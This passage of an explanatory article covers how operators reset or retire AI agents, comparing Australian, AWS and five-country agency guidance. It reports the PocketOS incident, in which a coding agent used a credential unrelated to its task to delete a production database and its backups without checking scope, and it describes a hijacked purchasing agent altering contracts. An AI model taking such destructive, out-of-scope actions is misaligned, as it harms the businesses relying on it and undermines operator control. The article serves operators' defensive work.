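
If the operator revokes the agent's login after it has placed an order but before it has saved the confirmation, the operator may not know that the order exists. A new instance might then place the order again, much as the restored agents did in the payment tests by Zheng and colleagues. In a routine reset, the operator can let the current purchase finish before revoking the login.

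If the agent is doing damage, revocation comes before the inventory. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend doing several things at once: revoking credentials and ending sessions, blocking outgoing connections, disabling tools and freezing the agent's state, and restricting data while increasing logging. This may interrupt legitimate work and leave purchases half-finished, so the operator compares the marketplace's records with the agent's afterwards.

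### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Deleting too much can be worse than leaving something behind. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The incident wasn't a reset, but an operator cleaning up after an agent could make the same kind of mistake.

According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Jer Crane, the founder of the affected company, said that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database and its backups, and a single request deleted them all in nine seconds.

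Information Age reports that the agent used a token Crane described as completely unrelated to its task. The newest backup he could find elsewhere was three months old, so car rental companies seemed to have lost every booking since then. Railway later recovered the data.

Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may not be accurate, but an operator needs to make that check in step 5, because an agent's name on a server shows who created the server, but not who uses it now.

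The token was evidently available to an agent whose task didn't require it, as a leftover key from an old run would be.

Before the incident, Railway customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through the dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since made API deletions reversible for 48 hours too, according to a company post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

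A delay like this is useful in a reset, but somebody can still restore the deleted item for two days. The operator should therefore check again after the delay ends before calling the reset complete. The operator should also keep backups apart from the originals. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend storage that the agent's credentials can't reach.

### What official guidance covers

The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technology standards for the Australian government, announced an addendum on AI agents on June 4. Its criterion for shutting down a system covers agents' processes, data, memory, tools, logs and resources. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* recommends an automated procedure that removes resources, revokes permissions, updates a registry of agents and notifies dependent systems.

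| Layer | Australia's shutdown criterion | AWS's lifecycle guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Not named, though "agent-specific data or memory" could include it | Omitted |
| Stored memory | Decommission it | Omitted here, although AWS covers memory in its security guidance |
| Credentials | Not named | Revoke permissions |
| Running processes | Shut them down securely; triggers not named | Halt operations in an emergency; triggers not named |
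| Provisioned infrastructure | Remove or repurpose it | Remove it after checking what depends on it |
| Commitments | Omitted | Notify dependent systems; outside parties not named |

On memory and credentials, each document covers what the other omits. The Australian omission of credentials is odd because the Digital Transformation Agency lists "lingering access" among the risks of failing to decommission an agent in time. An agency could meet the criterion as worded and still leave a working key in place.

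Neither document covers promises to outsiders. The hotel group could follow both and still receive 200 kg of coffee that nobody expects. This is probably because both documents are about retiring systems that an organisation set up itself, so they focus on what the organisation gave the agent and less on what the agent later created or promised. AWS's registry already records each agent's owner and dependencies, and a field for open commitments would be simple to add.

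The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, contains no procedure for retiring or resetting an agent, but several of its recommendations would help with one. It recommends that credentials expire when a job is complete and that people approve high-stakes actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. It also recommends that organisations compare their registry of agents with the agents running, which could reveal a forgotten one.

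The agencies also describe a purchasing agent with broad access to money, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. Revoking the agent's access would stop further changes, but somebody would still have to find the altered contracts and deal with the payments. The agencies use the scenario to explain excessive permissions and don't discuss this cleanup.

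None of the three documents gives a full order of steps. AWS comes closest, by asking operators to analyse dependencies before they remove anything.

### Does full clearing destroy useful work and evidence?

A complete reset loses useful information if the operator deletes everything without reviewing it. In the example, the operator would lose ten accurate supplier facts, a price database and the terms of two orders. Reviewing 14 records is clearly worth the time. With 10,000 records, the operator might do better to discard them and let the next agent collect the supplier facts again. If an agent is merely slow, the operator should leave its memory alone to avoid this loss.

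Evidence needs separate treatment, and the advice on it conflicts. Will Pocknell of the technology firm Insight told *IT Brew* that offboarding should make it almost as if "the agent never existed". In the same article, Bourgault recommends archiving the agent's prompts, knowledge and context so the company can restore it quickly. The Australian addendum tells agencies to remove or repurpose each agent's logs, but in another part of it, the Digital Transformation Agency asks them to capture all the information they need for record keeping, including prompts, inputs and outputs.

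These aims are compatible if the operator keeps evidence where no agent can read or change it. The hotel group can remove the old conversation from every place an agent might load it, and keep a copy for auditors. Shah and Kathrotia propose a log in which each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes can be detected. They would encrypt sensitive text or restrict access to it. Bourgault's archive is instead used to bring the old agent back, which is reasonable when a replacement agent fails, but not when the operator has doubts about the old agent's aims.

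### Would disposable environments make this unnecessary?

The reset would be much easier if the hotel group had given the run its own cloud account and kept everything it could there. Closing the account would then clear 23 of the 27 items by deleting the context, the 14 memory records, the two jobs and the five resources, and by making the cloud key useless. The startup script would disappear along with the server, even if nobody knew the script existed.

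The marketplace login, the mailbox token and the two orders would remain. The hotel group would also lose its own copies of the order terms unless it had saved them first. A disposable account replaces most of the work in steps 2 to 5, but it makes the inventory in step 1 more important, because everything in the account disappears at once.

Separate environments also cost more to run, which is why projects like *CUA-Sandbox* try to reuse them. *CUA-Sandbox* uses a private environment for any component that it can't safely clean, even though sharing the component would be cheaper. An operator can make the same choice for individual tools and save disposable environments for the ones that are hardest to reset.

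### If nobody can prove that a reset is complete

Some completeness results do exist. *Forgetting Without Restarting* proves that restoring a checkpoint and replaying the session from there can exactly reproduce the state an agent would have had without a piece of information. If the session has T steps and the information first makes a difference at step τ, the number of steps to replay is

T − τ + 1

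For information that first matters at step 180 of 200, this is 21 steps. The paper also proves that no smaller number is enough in its setting. But the result concerns the agent's own execution state, so it can't show that a supplier has no order on file or that nobody copied a key.

The objection therefore holds for agents that have worked with outside systems. But an incomplete reset can still remove most of the danger, and doing the steps in the right order helps even with leftovers the operator never finds. For example, a forgotten script can do much less once its credentials no longer work, and there is less trouble from a forgotten purchase order if somebody is still reading the purchasing mailbox.

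The operator can state exactly what it checked. For the purchasing agent, the operator could list the cloud account, scheduler, marketplace and mailbox, with the date of each search and the items it kept. It should also list the places it couldn't search, such as suppliers' own chat systems, so that whoever receives an unexpected delivery in December knows where to look.
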